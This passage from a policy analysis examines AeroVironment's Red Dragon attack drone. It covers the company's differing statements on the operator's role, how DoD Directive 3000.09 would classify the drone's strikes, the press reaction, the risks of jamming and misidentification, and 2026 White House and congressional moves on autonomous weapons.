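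On this evidence, Red Dragon is in production and has one identified Army order. A program would make further orders more likely but would not guarantee them. In March 2026, for example, the US Space Force terminated AV's contract under a satellite antenna program, and AV removed about $1.5 billion from its backlog of unfunded work.

AV and the Army do not appear to have announced another Red Dragon order, a delivery or any use in combat between September and early December 2026. In its quarterly results of 9 September, AeroVironment (2026) reported "landmark strategic wins" and a record $1.5 billion in unfilled funded orders, but did not break either down by product. The company's inventories grew by about $98 million in three months. Some of that increase may be Red Dragons or their parts, but AV makes many other products.

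## The autonomy claims, US policy and the reactions

AV has described the human role in a Red Dragon strike in several ways, some of them hard to reconcile. US policy allows weapons more independence than many people assume, so the human role can't be inferred from the policy alone. Under Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Red Dragon's category depends mainly on whether a person or the drone selects the target.

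### What AV says about the operator

AeroVironment used its boldest wording in a social media post on launch day: "Red Dragon doesn't wait for orders." SOFX's *Army Buys Red Dragon Strike Drone as Lethal Autonomy Rules Remain Undefined* (2026) reproduces the post. In a milder press release that day, the company described target detection as a way "to aid the operator in making decisions". Its data sheet, *One Way Attack Red Dragon* (2025), lists "onboard decision-making" as a feature. Michael Bigney told TWZ that the design used an "optional man in the loop" concept.

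| AV's wording | Where it appeared | What it most likely describes |
|---|---|---|
| "Doesn't wait for orders" | Launch-day post | A capability, in advertising language |
| "Onboard decision-making" | Data sheet | A capability, though AV does not specify which decisions |
| "Fully autonomous capable" | Press release and data sheet | A capability |
| "To aid the operator" | Press release | Normal use |
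| "Optional man in the loop" | Bigney's interview | Normal use with a person, and possibly a capability to do without one |

Most of these statements are compatible. An aircraft could be "fully autonomous capable" even if every customer insisted on approving each strike. But if "orders" in the post includes permission to attack, the post contradicts Bigney's account, in which the operator answers go or no go.

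The most important word in the table, "optional", is ambiguous. It could mean that a customer can have the approval step removed, that an operator can turn it off for a particular mission, or just that nobody has to fly the aircraft by hand. Bigney immediately went on to mention "limited user interaction", which supports the last reading. AV has not disclosed whether it offers a version that strikes without approval, or how it set up the Army's aircraft.

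### How Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons

The latest known version of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can also do this, but its operators can stop an attack before it causes unacceptable damage.

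The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, equates semi-autonomous weapons with human-in-the-loop systems and operator-supervised weapons with human-on-the-loop systems.

One definition depends on what a weapon "can" do and the other on how it is "intended" to be used, so a weapon that could attack by itself, but whose users always approve its strikes, seems to fit both. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by Anduril, another American company. An Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive says the operator makes the final call.

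The same could be true of Red Dragon. Its category would depend on how a strike happens:

| How the strike happens | Category | Does it need senior Pentagon review? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator approves each strike | Semi-autonomous | No, unless the weapon also has an autonomous mode |
| The drone strikes unless the operator stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, for an attack weapon like Red Dragon |
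| The link fails and the drone strikes a target its software chose | Autonomous | Yes |

**The operator approves each strike** in the mission Bigney described. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, identify and prioritize possible targets, as long as the operator keeps control over which ones it attacks. A Red Dragon would qualify as semi-autonomous if it identified a truck as a possible target and waited for the operator's approval to attack. It would still qualify if the radio failed after the approval, because a person would already have selected the truck.

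**The operator can only stop a strike.** The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons from senior review, mainly those that defend bases, vehicles or ships against incoming attacks. Red Dragon searches for targets, so it would not qualify. Supervision also needs a working link. Under the directive, operators should be able to intervene even when a weapon fails, and jamming counts as a cause of failure. If the drone attacked unless told to stop, jamming would leave the operator unable to stop it, so it is doubtful that the weapon would still count as operator-supervised.

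If the link fails and the drone strikes anyway, the category depends on what the crew selected before losing contact. If they chose a particular building, the strike would probably be semi-autonomous. The directive also classes some missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that crews do what they can to ensure that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. An attack on a lone warship in a small target box at sea might meet that condition.

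Under the directive, a general class of target, or even a "particular model of tank or aircraft", is not a specific target group, so a type of truck in a large target box would not be one either. If Red Dragon attacked whichever matching truck it found first, the software would be selecting the target.

Some cases fall between these two. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends drones against a tank formation it saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and the directive does not make clear whether the drones may still hunt for them one by one. This problem would often be harder with Red Dragon, because its longer flights last hours.

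### What the directive requires

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 update, told reporters at the time that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means human involvement in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A commander who understood Red Dragon's limits, set a narrow target box and ordered the attack might therefore meet the requirement without approving the final target.

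Officials sometimes describe a stricter rule. In June 2026, a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official also cited the directive to support the claim that an operator has always been in the loop, but its 2023 text does not require this.

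Both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons need realistic testing against enemies who use countermeasures. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further input. A target box would help Red Dragon meet the second requirement, but it would not prevent the software from choosing the wrong vehicle inside the box.

The directive allows for some mistakes. It calls for reducing the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and explicitly not to the lowest possible level.

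Software changes after the initial operational tests require further testing. A new target-recognition model, for example, could change which objects the drone mistakes for targets. The extra testing could limit how quickly the Army adopts new versions of Red Dragon, which AV's Jeff Rodrian told TWZ would "move at the speed of software".

### Senior review of autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons outside the exemptions also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Their checks include the legal review and how the design deals with risks to people and objects that are not targets. The deputy secretary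 of defense can waive the process for an urgent military need.

A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from this senior review only if it has no mode in which its users intend it to act autonomously. If the Army's Red Dragons have a mode for striking without approval, they should need the review even if soldiers normally approve every strike.

Neither the Pentagon nor AV appears to have published a review of Red Dragon, or a decision that it did not need one. This is only weak evidence that no review took place, because the directive does not require the Pentagon to publish the results. The Army's order does not show that there was a review, because the directive's definition of "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments, and the Army has not explained how it will use the aircraft.

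Congress may know more than the public does. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must report to the defense committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and must also tell Congress about any waiver.

The directive applies only to the US Defense Department. A foreign customer could set its own rules for approving Red Dragon strikes, although the US government would have to approve the sale.

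Written policy is also only a partial guide to what weapon programs do. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and NPR does not name Red Dragon among them.

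### How the press reacted

TWZ called Red Dragon "a new and significant step forward", mainly because it can navigate and find targets with so little human help. It also noted that the camera-based systems emit no radio signals that could give the aircraft away. It stressed that an operator was still in the loop, which it considered consistent with US policy.

TWZ had called the removal of human approval "troubling" in an earlier feature on cheap attack drones. A drone that needs approval is much less useful against moving targets far away, so armed forces have a strong reason to drop the requirement. TWZ expected some of America's adversaries to do so even if the United States did not.

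When the Army placed its order a year later, DefenseScoop said it was unclear how much autonomy the Pentagon would allow. US officials had said that a person should be "on the loop" for lethal decisions. SOFX pointed out that no public guidance explained how this would apply to Red Dragon once its communications degraded. This is a good objection, because a person on the loop needs a communications link to stop the attack.

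None of these three articles quotes an outside expert or campaign group about Red Dragon. Just Security discusses AV's Switchblade 600 but not Red Dragon. It also warns that defense companies often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, which is a good reason not to take AV's launch-day post literally.

### Jamming, misidentification and accountability

The main military argument for autonomous strikes is that jamming could defeat any aircraft that had to wait for an operator's approval. The Congressional Research Service gives a similar reason for wanting autonomous weapons in general. It adds that senior US officials have said competitors might compel the United States to develop them. Russia may already have such a weapon. Just Security cites the Russian V2U drone, which can reportedly choose and attack targets without a link to an operator.

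The US government also argued in a 2018 white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that automated identification and targeting could protect civilians by making strikes more accurate. This could be true if the software recognized targets better than a hurried operator looking at a poor image. AV has not published the accuracy figures needed to test that for Red Dragon.

About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations want a preemptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Their concerns include operational risk, accountability and compliance with the law of war, which requires armed forces to distinguish military targets from civilians and to avoid disproportionate civilian harm.

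Jamming makes misidentification more dangerous because it cuts off the operator who might have noticed the mistake. Many aircraft with the same software could also make the same mistake, while different operators would probably make different ones. Even a correct identification does not settle whether a strike is lawful, because recognizing a military truck does not establish whether destroying it would justify the likely harm to people nearby.

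The official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility with the operator and the chain of command, but this may be hard to apply. In Just Security's example of the scattered tanks, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful strike on tanks that the drones found later.

Evidence would also be hard to recover, because Red Dragon destroys itself when it attacks, probably along with any records on board. If jamming had stopped it from sending images back, investigators might have no way to find out what its software had detected.

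Striking without a link is easiest to accept when a person chose a fixed target before launch, and the directive would probably treat that strike as semi-autonomous. It is much harder to accept for moving vehicles, where autonomy would add most to Red Dragon's usefulness but the drone could also most easily confuse the target with something else.

### The order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews. The directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

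The memorandum calls for adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not specify whether a person must approve each strike, and it does not mention Red Dragon.

News coverage from September to early December 2026 shows no sign of a new directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without publicizing it. It must notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days, but that does not guarantee a public announcement.

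The Pentagon has continued to reorganize its drone forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that a new command for drones and other autonomous systems should begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. The article does not mention the directive or Red Dragon.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the 90-day deadline. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The United States could also lose access to foreign bases after such an incident, so an enemy would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. Gallego asked the Pentagon how it would prevent this and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He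 did not mention Red Dragon in the letter.

Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon by then, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritize reliability, but he also saw an opportunity for Congress to codify the human role in decisions about force.

### Proposals in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill on 10 June. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the draft encourages the Pentagon to use autonomous weapons more but would also write the directive's review process into law. The weapons would have to allow human supervision and intervention, and record how they selected their targets. The Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses.

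The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that the weapons worked against realistic enemies. But the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so it might struggle to take on the extra work.

The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave more of the details to the department.

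A separate bill by Senator Mark Kelly, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), calls for fail-safe mechanisms that would let people take manual control of a jammed weapon. This would be difficult with a drone hundreds of kilometers away, since manual control needs the link that the enemy is jamming. The bill allows for such problems by applying the requirement only "when appropriate given system design".

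Kelly's bill would also require the testing office to certify any weapon "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets without human supervision" before fielding. The directive's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends instead on the modes the military intends to use. Under the bill, a drone that could strike by itself might need certification even if the Army planned to approve every attack. The bill does not name Red Dragon, but the requirement could apply to it if AV's phrase "fully autonomous capable" includes choosing and attacking targets.

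The Senate committee included substantial parts of Kelly's bill in its draft. Liang wrote in the summer that it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the draft's provisions on autonomous weapons.
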